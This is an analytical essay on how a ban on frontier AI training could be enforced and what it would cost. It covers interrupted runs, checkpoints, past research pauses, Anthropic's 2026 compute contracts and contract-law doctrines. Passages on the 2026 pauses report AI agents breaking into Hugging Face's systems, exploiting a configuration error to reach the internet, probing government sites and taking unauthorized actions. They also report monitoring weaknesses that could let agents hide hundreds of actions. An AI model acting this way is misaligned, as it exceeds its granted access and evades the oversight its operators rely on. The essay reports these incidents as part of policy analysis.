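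Congress also acted after the experiment had worked but before AT&T had built a commercial system, so the company had little equipment that could be left unused. The leading AI labs, by contrast, already have large businesses, data centers and long contracts for computing power. Their situation is closer to the one AT&T would have faced if Congress had waited until all 50 satellites were in orbit.

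Enforcement was easy in 1962 because the government controlled the rockets. Congress could favor Comsat without inspectors or a detailed list of forbidden activities, and AT&T could not carry on alone. An AI lab with its own chips needs no comparable service from the state, so a training ban would have to use the law to stop work the lab still had the means to continue.

Kennedy's officials could present Comsat as protection against one dominant company, but a joint AI project would end the competition that now exists among several frontier labs. Its supporters would have to justify the monopoly on grounds of safety.

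Shares could still be part of a settlement. An excluded lab without the cash AT&T had might receive them in exchange for chips, trained models or research that the project could use. The two sides would then have to agree on the value of those assets, just after the ban had lowered their price.

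## Work already under way when the order comes: interruptions in 2014 and 2026

Congress settled the satellite question before AT&T began building a commercial system. When a ban on frontier training took effect, at least one lab would probably be partway through a large run, with hundreds of millions of dollars already spent on it.

The odds depend on how long runs take. A cluster of 100,000 H100s needs about 290 days to reach 10^27 FLOP, but newer chips are faster. Nvidia's B200 has a little over twice the H100's peak speed, so in a well-run job each chip can sustain about 10^15 operations a second. For 100,000 of them:

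10^27 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15) = 10^7 seconds ≈ 116 days

A lab that starts one such run a year is in the middle of it 32 percent of the time. If five labs do this and their starting dates are unrelated, the probability that a ban catches at least one run is

1 − 0.68^5 ≈ 85 percent

Labs may well start their big runs at similar times, for instance when a new generation of chips arrives. That would make a ban more likely to interrupt several runs at once, but also more likely to interrupt none.

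Which runs must stop also depends on the threshold. This cluster would pass the MIRI agreement's limit of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, so nearly every large run in progress would already be over it. Under Forethought's limit of 10^27 FLOP, a lab could be 100 days into a run planned to be three times that size and still be within the law. It could train for another two weeks, stop just short of the limit and sell the result.

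### What a checkpoint is worth

Stopping a run is technically easy because training software is built to handle the frequent breakdowns of large clusters. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, it counted 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. The software regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of everything needed to resume. A checkpoint contains the parameters, two running averages for each parameter that steer the next adjustments, and the run's place in the training data. For a model with a trillion parameters, a typical checkpoint takes up about 12 terabytes and the parameters alone can fit into two, so either can be stored on one large hard drive.

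A checkpoint from the middle of a run is already valuable, because most of the improvement comes early. Researchers at DeepMind estimated in 2022 that the part of a model's prediction error that more data can remove shrinks in proportion to D^−0.28, where D is the number of training tokens. Halving the data multiplies this part of the error by 2^0.28, or about 1.21. By that estimate, a model stopped halfway has only 21 percent more of it than the finished model would have had. (The researchers fitted the formula to much smaller models, so the figure is rough.)

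A checkpoint taken from the middle of a run usually does somewhat worse than this, because training keeps making fairly large adjustments to the model until near the end. A short final phase with shrinking adjustments, often 10 to 20 percent of a run, recovers most of the difference. So anyone who stole a half-trained model could turn it into a good one with far less computing power than the lab had already used. The stolen model would also lack the post-training that teaches it to refuse dangerous requests.

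Any rule for unfinished runs therefore has to cover the checkpoint as well as the chips. It also has to count the computation used to produce the checkpoint toward the total for any run that continues from it. Otherwise, a lab could load the checkpoint and call the remaining training a new, smaller run.

### The virus research pause of 2014

On October 17, 2014, the White House halted new federal funding for some gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that give an organism new or stronger abilities. The pause covered work that could be expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more transmissible among them through the air. It followed a summer of safety failures at federal laboratories. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had possibly exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax and had shipped a flu sample contaminated with a deadly bird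 flu.

The government withheld new money for the experiments but did not outlaw them, and it asked researchers who already had public or private funding to stop voluntarily. Laboratories kept their virus stocks, so they could resume the experiments later, much as an AI lab can resume training from a checkpoint.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, at first identified 18 affected projects at 14 institutions. Its director, Francis Collins, later put the total at 21 and said that NIH had exempted 10 of them over the following three years, five on influenza and five on MERS. The policy allowed an exemption if the head of the funding agency found the research urgently necessary to protect public health or national security.

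MERS shows why NIH needed the exemptions. The disease was spreading in Saudi Arabia, and scientists wanted to test vaccines and drugs on mice, which do not normally catch it. One way to make this possible is to adapt the virus until it makes mice ill. Because this makes the virus more harmful to a mammal, the pause covered the work, even though its purpose was to find a treatment. Virologists objected that the wording was too broad and could also cover routine work on flu vaccines and on tracking new strains. Nearly half the projects were eventually exempted, which supports their objection.

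One of the most disputed experiments of the period was already under way when the pause began. Ralph Baric's group at the University of North Carolina had built a hybrid virus from a mouse-adapted SARS virus and the surface protein of a bat coronavirus. NIH had the power to stop the work but let it continue during a review, which gave the group time to finish, and then approved it. In November 2015, the group reported in *Nature Medicine* that the hybrid could infect human airway cells, and acknowledged that review panels might consider similar studies too risky to pursue. Critics thought this study had been too risky as well.

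The pause had no end date and was to last until the government adopted a new policy, which took 38 months. In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services introduced a review, before funding, of projects expected to create, transfer or use enhanced versions of viruses that could cause a pandemic. In 2018 the department approved two bird-flu projects under the new system, at the two laboratories whose 2011 experiments had started the controversy. The public learned of the approvals only in early 2019, from a report in *Science*.

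A similar pause would cost an AI lab much more, because a half-trained model soon becomes outdated, whereas a frozen virus is as useful after three years as it was before. Withholding federal grants would also have little effect on a company that pays for its own training.

### The withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026

The US government showed in 2026 that it could quickly interrupt a private lab's business. On June 12, Anthropic announced that it was taking its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, offline because the Commerce Department had barred foreign nationals from using them. The department acted under export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. Anthropic withdrew the models from everyone, presumably because it could not quickly check each user's nationality.

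Customers got no transition period. Roytburg (2026) wrote in *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* that investors now had to allow for a government willing to switch off the company's flagship product overnight. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had reportedly found that rephrasing a question could get Fable to give information about software vulnerabilities, and had taken the finding to the White House. Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said rival models could find them too. Dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the ability normal in any model that writes secure code. The order also took the models away from companies that had been using them to find flaws in their own software.

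The models returned on July 1, after 19 days. The lost revenue was probably modest. Anthropic took in more than $11.5 billion in the second quarter, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai (刘, 2026, *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*). That averages about $126 million a day across all products, or $2.4 billion over 19 days. The loss must have been a fraction of this, since the older Claude models stayed on sale and some customers could switch to them. By the end of July, Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion, about 40 percent above the second quarter's average pace. Customers did not leave in large numbers, though growth might have been faster without the withdrawal.

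Some of the damage would take longer to appear. A cloud analyst quoted by Roytburg expected foreign customers to gradually switch to suppliers in their own countries, and thought OpenAI might hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions to a similar order.

The order stopped people from using finished models but didn't restrict training. A training ban would stop training but leave finished models in use, so an excluded lab would lose little revenue in the first weeks and much more later, as its models aged. Existing export law might still be able to interrupt a training run, because American rules can treat giving a foreign national access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export. If an order of this kind covered a half-trained model, a lab could have to remove many of its own engineers from the run.

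### The training pauses of August to November 2026

Later in the year, OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted some of their own training. The announcements sounded alike but covered quite different things.

| Announced | Lab | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 18 | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks; the largest planned run stayed on hold |
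| September 1 | Anthropic | Higher-risk reinforcement learning on unreleased models, and some cybersecurity tests | Several weeks; some of the training tasks stayed on hold |
| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its most capable models | Until October 1 |
| November 30 | Anthropic | The start of pretraining for its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January |

OpenAI's August pause followed the July incident in which its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Tests had also suggested that an upcoming model, Astra, might have "critical" cyber abilities (Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*). Smaller runs continued. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next models would still arrive soon and the pause would affect later ones (刘). He wrote that the whole field would have to agree on safety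 standards but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime" (ABC News' *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack* (2026)).

Anthropic used its summer pause to install real-time monitoring and strengthen the sealed environments where it trains and tests models. According to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026), the company also moved about 150 product engineers to teams working on security, reliability and privacy, and gave pretraining researchers security work. Each team had to meet set criteria before returning to its previous work. A lab that had to stop a run could give its staff similar useful work for a few months, but after a permanent ban they could not return to their old jobs.

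In September 2026 a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. The company had just disclosed that it was reviewing other incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching government websites. It stopped training its latest models, said it would resume only when confident of additional safeguards, and added that it expected to pause again as AI developed (KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. Training resumed on October 1, but OpenAI did not announce this until October 23 (BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026), so a regulator relying on the company's announcements would have learned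 of it three weeks late.

Anthropic's six-week delay in November was different again because the run had not begun, so the company had no unfinished model to store and could use the chips for something else. Amodei wrote that no incident or suspected incident had prompted the decision, and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety by January (ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026)).

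Outsiders cannot easily tell how much Anthropic gave up. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on post-training anyway. Another replied that someone inside would probably expose a fake pause. The risk of exposure offers some protection, but enforcing a law would require access to the training logs. In August, some readers had similarly suspected, in OpenAI's case, that a lab could use a safety pause to cover for a run that was going badly.

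Even if Anthropic's delay is entirely genuine, its effect is probably small. Lifland estimates that it would set back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, assuming the rest of the company's research continues. Anthropic also said it would experiment with a 14-day wait before using a new frontier model in research on improving later ones. Under the same forecasting model, keeping to this wait throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. If these forecasts are roughly right, a regulator dealing with an unfinished run should worry more about whether the lab is allowed to use the resulting model to build a better one than about exactly when the run finishes.

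### Stopping at once

A government could order every run above the threshold to stop on the day of the ban and have the checkpoints sealed. The lab might encrypt them with a key split between itself and the regulator, so that neither could open them alone. Inspectors could confirm that the sealed copies existed, but would find it much harder to show that there were no others, since a long run leaves many checkpoints on different machines.

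A long seal costs the owner nearly as much as confiscation would. At an assumed $3 per chip-hour, the 116-day run costs about $830 million, and a lab ordered to stop halfway has spent about $415 million. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, anyone still allowed to train could match the half-finished model after two years for about $46 million.

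An immediate stop without warning gives labs no reason to start a run at the last minute. With a year's notice, a lab could complete three full runs on the cluster in the example before the ban took effect. The government avoided this problem in 2014 by withholding new money starting on the day of the announcement. A treaty among several countries, or an act of Congress, would almost certainly be public for months before taking effect.

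### Finishing under supervision

Letting labs finish their runs under supervision would avoid most of the waste. The supervisors could be embedded evaluators, outsiders with roughly the access of an employee. Amodei wants every frontier lab to accept such evaluators, and Anthropic has already begun working with some.

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computation used for the inference it monitors, though the figure varies between tasks. *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) describes how the system is meant to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity and to pause the work automatically if they cannot resolve the alert in that time. The system would probably still miss some suspicious activity. The evaluation groups METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring,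 including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified this, BNN Bloomberg reported.

Pretraining is easier to supervise than reinforcement learning. A model in pretraining only predicts text, so the main danger during the run is theft. In reinforcement learning the model takes actions, and both companies paused this stage because of the incidents of 2026. A regulator could therefore let a lab complete pretraining under guard, then decide whether to allow reinforcement learning.

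If supervised completion is open to any run in progress on the day of the ban, labs with advance notice have a strong reason to start one before then. A lab could even start with a poor design and improve it during the run. Competitors that had just finished a run, or were about to start one, would not benefit from the rule.

### Transferring the run

The joint project could instead take over the checkpoint and finish the run. This would preserve the work without leaving an excluded lab with a new frontier model. But a checkpoint is of limited use without the training code, the data and people who know both. The project might use different chips, and the lab's licenses for some of the data might not allow a transfer. In practice, the project would have to hire part of the team or pay the lab to finish the run as a contractor.

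The price offered for unfinished runs would affect what labs did before the ban. If the project promised to refund whatever a lab had spent, starting a run before the ban would carry almost no financial risk, and every lab with spare chips would do it. Labs with failing runs would be the most eager to sell. Paying based on tests of the model would address the problem of failing runs, but could still encourage labs to rush into starting good ones. The project could limit that rush by refusing to buy any run begun after it first announced the offer.

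### Exempting runs begun before a cut-off date

Laws often spare activity that began before they took effect, a practice called grandfathering. The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, does this for general-purpose models. Under Article 111, a company that placed such a model on the European market before August 2, 2025 has until August 2, 2027 to comply with the Act's rules for these models. Models released later, including any still in training on the 2025 date, had to comply as soon as they were released.

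A test based on release gives companies a reason to rush models out, but there is little sign that the leading labs did so in 2025. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.1 on August 5 and OpenAI released GPT-5 on August 7, so both missed the two-year grace period by less than a week. The extra time would have been of little value to them, since the Act mainly required documentation, a copyright policy and, for the largest models, risk assessments. The European Commission also could not fine anyone under these rules until August 2026. An exemption from a training ban would be far more valuable, because it could decide which labs owned the last frontier models outside the joint project.

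A training ban modelled on Article 111 would give a year's notice and exempt models released before the cut-off. Each lab would then try to finish and release whatever it could in that year, and might cut safety testing to meet the date. If the exemption instead depended on when training began, labs would have less reason to rush a release, but they could start one more run just before the ban and finish it afterward.

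Labs might also never finish training an exempt model. The Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later training of a model as part of the same model, counting from the start of its large pretraining run. That rule is reasonable for paperwork, but in a training ban it would let a lab keep training an exempt model for years and end up with something far beyond what the ban was meant to allow.

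The simplest defense is to backdate the cut-off, for example to the day governments first announce the plan, as they sometimes do with tax changes. Labs would then gain nothing by starting a run while the law was being negotiated. To claim the exemption, a lab would have to show that its run began before the cut-off. It could do this without handing over the model by regularly sending the regulator a hash of its latest checkpoint, a short code computed from the file that would almost certainly be different if the file changed. Labs would have to start filing hashes before anyone knew the cut-off date, so a registration rule would need to come well before the ban.

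The exemption would also need a size limit. A lab could register the number of parameters and training tokens it planned to use, which together determine the total FLOP, and train only up to that total. A deadline of perhaps 150 days would allow time for breakdowns in a 116-day run, but not for a second run.

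## Compute, lease and power contracts: Anthropic's 2026 filings

A lab that has stopped its last frontier training run still has to pay for its chips. Outsiders could only guess at the size of these bills before Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (October 26, 2026), the prospectus for its share sale. This section uses Anthropic as the example only because its commitments are public. They don't imply that Anthropic would be the excluded lab, and Forethought's proposal names it as a possible contractor to the joint project.

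### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Anthropic amended the prospectus three times in November, changing some figures, so press accounts from different weeks disagree. The November 10 amendment puts the company's purchase and lease obligations at $900.9 billion, most of it for computing and related infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic's $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). Of this, $70.7 billion is due in the year after September 30, 2026, and $451.6 billion before the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. A confidential draft that Reuters saw in September gave a much lower figure, at least $518 billion over a decade with six partners, according to KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout*.

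The firmest commitments are to three cloud companies. Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, takes these minimums from the amendment of November 2 and works out the yearly averages:

| Supplier | Minimum spending | Period | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | $16.5 billion |
| Amazon | $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | $11.0 billion |
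| Microsoft | $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | $6.7 billion |
| Total | $276.2 billion | | about $34 billion |

Anthropic must pay these minimums "regardless of actual usage", according to the prospectus quoted in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). If it spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it owes that supplier the difference, subject to some adjustments and exceptions. It can end any of the three contracts only if the supplier seriously breaches it and fails to fix the breach. It can also cancel blocks of capacity that Microsoft has not delivered.

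*Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) found that $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion in commitments in the November 2 version of Anthropic's filing is for arrangements that a party can still terminate or that depend on conditions, such as the supplier raising money or getting permits. Only $4.3 billion of that falls due in the first year, so nearly all of the first year's bill is firm. Anthropic also expects to pay $125 billion to $150 billion for additional Google chips between 2028 and 2031, but leaves this estimate out of its table of obligations because the amount depends on delivery, prices and other conditions.

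Anthropic has also begun to lease chips directly. In a program called Anthropic Direct, it leases the chips for five years, while other companies find the site, building and electricity and run the data center. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) puts the rent at $125.2 billion before interest. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) gives $161.2 billion for leases of equipment from the chip company Broadcom. Interest may explain part of the difference. Across all suppliers, Anthropic's computing contracts last from one to 20 years.

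Anthropic's customers have promised it much less than it has promised its suppliers. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that many can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. In June the company had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, roughly 1 percent of its commitments to suppliers. Amodei said in December 2025 that Anthropic has to arrange capacity years before it knows how much revenue the capacity will bring, and that it plans around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of what it thinks possible. A training ban could easily push revenue below that scenario.

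### How much of the computing is frontier training

A ban would affect only some of this capacity, because Anthropic also needs chips to serve its customers. Kahn puts research computing and infrastructure at $9.7 billion for the first half of 2026 and serving customers at $2.4 billion, which would make research 80 percent of the total.

But those two figures add up to $12.1 billion, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Lists Remaining Performance Obligations and Commitments* (2026) puts Anthropic's entire compute and infrastructure expense for the half-year at $8.945 billion. The lower figure is probably right, since it matches Zinner's statement that these costs were 55 percent of the half-year's $16.3 billion revenue. The $9.7 billion may well include salaries and other research costs. If the $2.4 billion is all computing, about $6.5 billion, or 73 percent of the $8.945 billion, remains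 for research and other internal uses.

Most of that is unlikely to be frontier training. Labs also use research chips for small test runs, to generate and filter training data, to test finished models and to study safety. The 10^27 FLOP run in the earlier example costs about $830 million, so one such run in the half-year would have taken 13 percent of the $6.5 billion, or about 9 percent of all Anthropic's computing. OpenAI's spending seems to have been similar. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research computing in 2024, and only a small part of it on the final training runs of the models it released.

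A ban with a threshold of 10^27 FLOP might directly stop about a tenth of Anthropic's computing. At 10^24, it would also cover many experiments, and the share could approach 73 percent. Experiments that stayed legal would lose some of their value, because researchers run many of them to prepare for a large run that could no longer happen. The lab might therefore have little use for some of the chips it could still legally run.

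### Why the lab would still owe the money

A training ban leaves chip rental legal, so the cloud company can still deliver the computing power, and the lab can still use it to serve customers and pay the bill. Most of the legal arguments for getting out of the contracts fail for this reason.

Take-or-pay terms are especially hard to escape. Courts often treat them as giving the buyer two ways to perform, taking the goods or paying for them, so a buyer with no use for the goods can still perform by paying. In the 1980s, American gas pipeline companies tried to get out of such contracts after promising to buy more high-priced gas than they could sell, and the courts mostly enforced the contracts. Because the payment is part of the bargain and not compensation for a breach, the seller may not have to credit the buyer for reselling unused goods. A lab should therefore check whether its contracts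 let it sublet the capacity itself.

Many contracts have a force majeure clause, which excuses a party while an event beyond its control, such as a flood or a government order, prevents it from performing. These clauses often don't cover payments. Even one that did would do little for the lab, since a training ban doesn't stop the lab from receiving or paying for the capacity.

A change-in-law clause could be more useful. It settles in advance who bears the cost of a new law, for instance by adjusting the price or letting one side terminate. Anthropic published several contracts with its prospectus but blacked out large parts of the commercial agreements, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Zinner's list of exits from the three cloud contracts does not include a change in the law.

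International Minerals v. Llano, which a federal appeals court decided in 1985, shows how much the wording can matter. International Minerals, which processed potash in New Mexico, had a take-or-pay contract for natural gas when the state tightened its air-pollution rules. The company changed its process to comply and needed far less gas. Its contract required the minimum to be adjusted if the company was unable to receive gas for reasons beyond its control, and the court excused it from paying for the gas it no longer took. A lab with a similar clause could argue that a ban had left it unable to use its chips, but the supplier would answer that the lab could run inference on them.

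The lab could also plead illegality, because a court will not enforce a promise to do something that the law now forbids. That would end a contract to carry out a frontier training run for someone else, but not an ordinary contract for computing power, which contains no such promise.

The remaining doctrine, frustration of purpose, lets a court release a party when an event that neither side planned for has destroyed nearly all of the contract's value to that party, even though both sides could still perform. The classic example is Krell v. Henry, an English case of 1903. Henry had hired rooms in London to watch King Edward VII's coronation procession, which did not take place on the planned days because the king fell ill. The rooms were still available, but Henry did not have to pay the rest of the rent.

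American courts have applied the doctrine sparingly. In August 1941 a car dealer took a five-year lease on a site in Beverly Hills, which he could use only to sell new cars and for related work such as repairs. In January 1942 the federal government stopped sales of new cars, then allowed sales to the military and to high-priority buyers. The landlords offered to let the dealer use the site for other purposes or sublet it, and to lower the rent if he could not make a profit. He left in March anyway. In Lloyd v. Murphy (1944), the California Supreme Court held that he still owed rent. The restrictions had reduced his business without destroying the value of the lease, and he could have foreseen them, because the country was already preparing for war when he signed.

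Both reasons count against an AI lab. Anthropic manages its computing power as "a single, fungible pool", in words Rijo quotes from the prospectus, and moves work between several kinds of chips from different suppliers. Pooling makes it easier to find other work for the training chips, but harder to argue that the purpose of any one contract was training.

A ban was also foreseeable. Hausenloy and colleagues proposed one in 2023, before Anthropic signed its present contracts with Google and Amazon in the spring of 2026. Courts do not always treat foreseeability as decisive. But a lab whose chief executive has publicly asked for the government to have the power to block training runs would struggle to argue that it did not foresee such a law when signing any future contract.

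A lower California court reached the opposite result in another 1944 case, 20th Century Lites v. Goodman. A restaurant owner had leased neon signs, and a wartime order then banned outdoor lighting between sunset and sunrise. The court excused him from further payments because, although he still had the signs, they were of almost no use to him if they had to stay dark at night.

Prohibition produced many similar disputes between landlords and saloon keepers. Courts generally released a tenant whose lease allowed only the sale of liquor, as a California court did in Industrial Development & Land Co. v. Goldschmidt (1922). If the lease also allowed another trade, such as a restaurant or a cigar store, the tenant usually had to keep paying rent, even when liquor had brought in most of the profit.

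Whether a training cluster is more like the car lot or the neon sign depends on how governments write the ban. Under Forethought's limit of 10^27 FLOP, the lab could still use every chip for other work, so its case would probably be weaker than the car dealer's. If inspectors had the chips switched off, as the MIRI agreement would allow, a lab renting them would be in almost the same position as the restaurant owner, and the supplier might be unable to deliver the capacity.

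A court might also suspend payments without ending the contract. In 2021 a Massachusetts judge excused the coffee chain Caffé Nero from rent for the months in 2020 when the state banned indoor dining, because the lease for its Boston café allowed takeout only as a sideline. A similar ruling could help a lab whose chips had to stay off for a few months while inspectors checked them.

Labs could avoid much of this uncertainty by negotiating now for a clause that lowers their minimum payments if the law forbids training above a certain size. Suppliers would charge for the clause because they would be taking on a risk that they cannot control either. Congress could instead write a release from these obligations into the ban, but this would only move the loss to the suppliers, who might seek compensation from the government.

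### One year's loss

A lab's yearly loss on its computing contracts is roughly

payments due × share used for banned work × (1 − share recovered)

The recovered share is what the lab saves or earns by using the chips for other work or subletting them. The table uses Anthropic's $70.7 billion for the payments. The shares in the middle two columns are assumptions, although the 10 and 73 percent follow from the spending figures above.

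| Ban | Used for banned work | Recovered | Loss in the first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| High threshold, only the largest runs stop | 10% | 80% | $1.4 billion |
| Middle threshold | 40% | 50% | $14 billion |
| Low threshold, nearly all research stops | 73% | 25% | $39 billion |

The recovered share falls from row to row because a stricter ban would make other labs look for new uses for their chips at the same time. This share affects the loss about as much as the threshold does. If the lab in the bottom row could recover 75 percent, its loss would drop from $39 billion to $13 billion.

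Anthropic would be well placed to reuse chips freed from training. In the third quarter of 2026 it had too little long-term capacity to meet demand, so it bought $5.0 billion of short-term computing at much higher prices. That was a main reason for its operating loss of $567 million on revenue of $17.0 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If demand held up, the freed chips could replace up to $20 billion a year of this expensive capacity. Anthropic could then drop its agreements with SpaceX, which either side can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. In the middle row of the table, the ban frees about $28 billion of computing, and replacing short-term capacity might absorb most of it.

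If $70.7 billion falls due in the first year and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030, payments after the first year average about $117 billion a year. With the shares in the bottom row, the yearly loss would rise to $64 billion. Some of the conditional contracts would probably have fallen through by then, which would reduce the loss.

The formula leaves out lost sales. If customers left for the joint project's models, the lab would have too much inference capacity as well.

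### Buildings and electricity

Anthropic seldom has to buy electricity itself, because its cloud suppliers and its partners in Anthropic Direct provide the power along with the building. Their power contracts can last much longer than a five-year chip lease. In 2024, for example, Microsoft agreed to buy 20 years of output from a restarted reactor at Three Mile Island.

Some utilities now use a form of take-or-pay too. In 2025 Ohio's regulator required large new data centers served by AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85 percent of the electricity they said they would need, for up to 12 years, whether or not they use it. A site that asked for 500 megawatts would pay for at least 425, even if its remaining work needed only 200.

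The owner of such a site could lose money even if the lab paid every bill on time. The owner presumably built the data center expecting the lab to lease a new generation of chips after five years. If the ban was still in force then, the lab might not renew, and the owner could owe minimum power payments for seven more years with no tenant.

Power is fairly easy to resell, since anyone on the same grid can use it. Suppose a generator has sold 500 megawatts to a data center at $80 per megawatt-hour and, after the tenant leaves, finds another buyer at $60. It loses $20 per megawatt-hour, or about $88 million a year on a contract that was worth $350 million a year. The substation and power lines that serve the site have no similar resale market. If the tenant's payments don't cover their cost, the utility may try to recover it from its other customers, which rules like Ohio's are meant to prevent.

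### If the lab stops paying

Anthropic could keep paying for several years. On September 30 it had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. In November it closed a public offering of 1.127 billion shares, which raised $93.5 billion before fees, most of it for the company (Anthropic, 2026). It also closed a private share sale planned at $26 billion.

Suppose this leaves about $245 billion. At the third quarter's pace, revenue is about $68 billion a year, and cash costs other than computing are about $23 billion. If revenue stopped growing and Anthropic took all the capacity it has contracted for, it would spend about $26 billion more than it took in during the first year and $72 billion more in each year after that. The money would run out in autumn 2030. If revenue fell by half as its models aged, the money would last until mid-2029. This calculation is rough, and the company would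 surely cut its other costs, but suppliers would probably have at least two years to prepare for a default.

Some of Anthropic's other funding could disappear sooner. According to Zinner, Google can defer up to $20 billion of further financing if Anthropic misses revenue targets, and Amazon provides up to $15 billion more in steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity. A lab that had stopped growing would have trouble meeting either condition.

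Broadcom is unusual because it both leases chips to Anthropic and lends it the rent. It has agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes, which are promises to pay later, instead of cash. The notes carry 9 percent interest, or 13 percent if Anthropic issues them during a period of breach, and the interest is added to the debt every quarter. At 9 percent, $1 billion of unpaid rent grows to about $1.56 billion in five years. The notes would help a lab that was short of cash, but the amount Broadcom could lose if the lab eventually failed would grow each quarter.

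How badly a default would hurt each supplier depends mainly on the supplier's size. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared the yearly value of Anthropic's commitments with each company's revenue:

| Supplier | Anthropic's yearly commitment as a share of the supplier's revenue |
|---|---|
| Nscale | about 2,300% |
| SpaceX | 63% |
| Broadcom | 39% |
| Akamai | 39% |
| Alphabet (Google) | 4.1% |
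| Microsoft | 2.1% |
| Amazon | 1.5% |

The three largest cloud companies could absorb the lost payments. Amazon would have more to lose as an investor than as a supplier, since it valued its notes and shares in Anthropic at $238.7 billion on September 30, more than twice the minimum Anthropic has agreed to spend with it. Amazon might well accept lower payments to keep Anthropic in business, as the landlords in Beverly Hills did when they offered to lower the rent.

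Nscale, a young company that builds AI data centers, could not be as generous. Anthropic's commitment to Nscale is worth about 23 times Nscale's revenue, so Nscale has to borrow against money it has yet to receive. Anthropic warns investors that some of its suppliers depend on outside financing and might deliver late, or not at all, if they cannot get it. After a training ban, lenders would probably become much more cautious about unbuilt sites.

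This could release the lab from some contracts without a lawsuit. Nscale has promised only its best efforts to raise the money. $34.9 billion of Anthropic's commitment to Lambda, another cloud company, ends if Lambda fails to secure the lease on its facility. The lab would be better off, but the supplier would lose its main customer, and anyone who had already paid for land or electrical equipment would have to find another use for it.

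Credit may already have been tight before any ban. Elon Musk wrote in October that debt markets had almost entirely closed to companies without substantial revenue from outside AI data centers, and he predicted that many small cloud companies would fail. Musk runs SpaceX, which competes with those companies, so he is not a neutral source. If he is even partly right, a small supplier that lost its biggest customer could not borrow to cover the lost revenue, and its lenders would be the next to lose money.

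If the lab went bankrupt, American law would let it drop unwanted contracts. Suppliers could claim damages, but they would share whatever money was left with the lab's other unsecured creditors. The law also caps a landlord's claim at one year's rent or the rent for 15 percent of the remaining term (at most three years), whichever is more, plus any overdue rent. A landlord with 15 years left at $1 billion a year could claim $2.25 billion of the $15 billion. Companies that lease out chips face no such cap, but a larger claim is worth little if the lab has nothing left.

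The joint project could prevent many of these defaults by taking over the lab's contracts. A project on the scale Forethought wants would need enormous computing power anyway. Suppliers would get a government-backed customer, and the lab would pay only for the capacity it kept. The project would have to negotiate with each supplier and might not want every kind of chip, but it could probably get good terms, since the suppliers would otherwise have to pursue their claims in bankruptcy court.

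## Moving a training cluster to other work: Colossus

A lab that can no longer train on its chips has to find another use for them, and so does a supplier whose tenant has stopped paying. Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built the Colossus 1 data center in Memphis to train its Grok models. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and in May it leased the whole site to Anthropic, one of xAI's main competitors. The handover took about a month. But Anthropic was badly short of computing power at the time, and an owner might not find such an eager tenant after a training ban.

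### From Grok to Claude

xAI set up Colossus 1 in a former Electrolux building in 2024 and had its first chips running within four months. By 2026 the site held about 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 30,000 of the newer B200s, according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026). Epoch estimates that this equals 276,000 H100s, that the computing equipment draws 340 megawatts, and that the site cost $12.9 billion.

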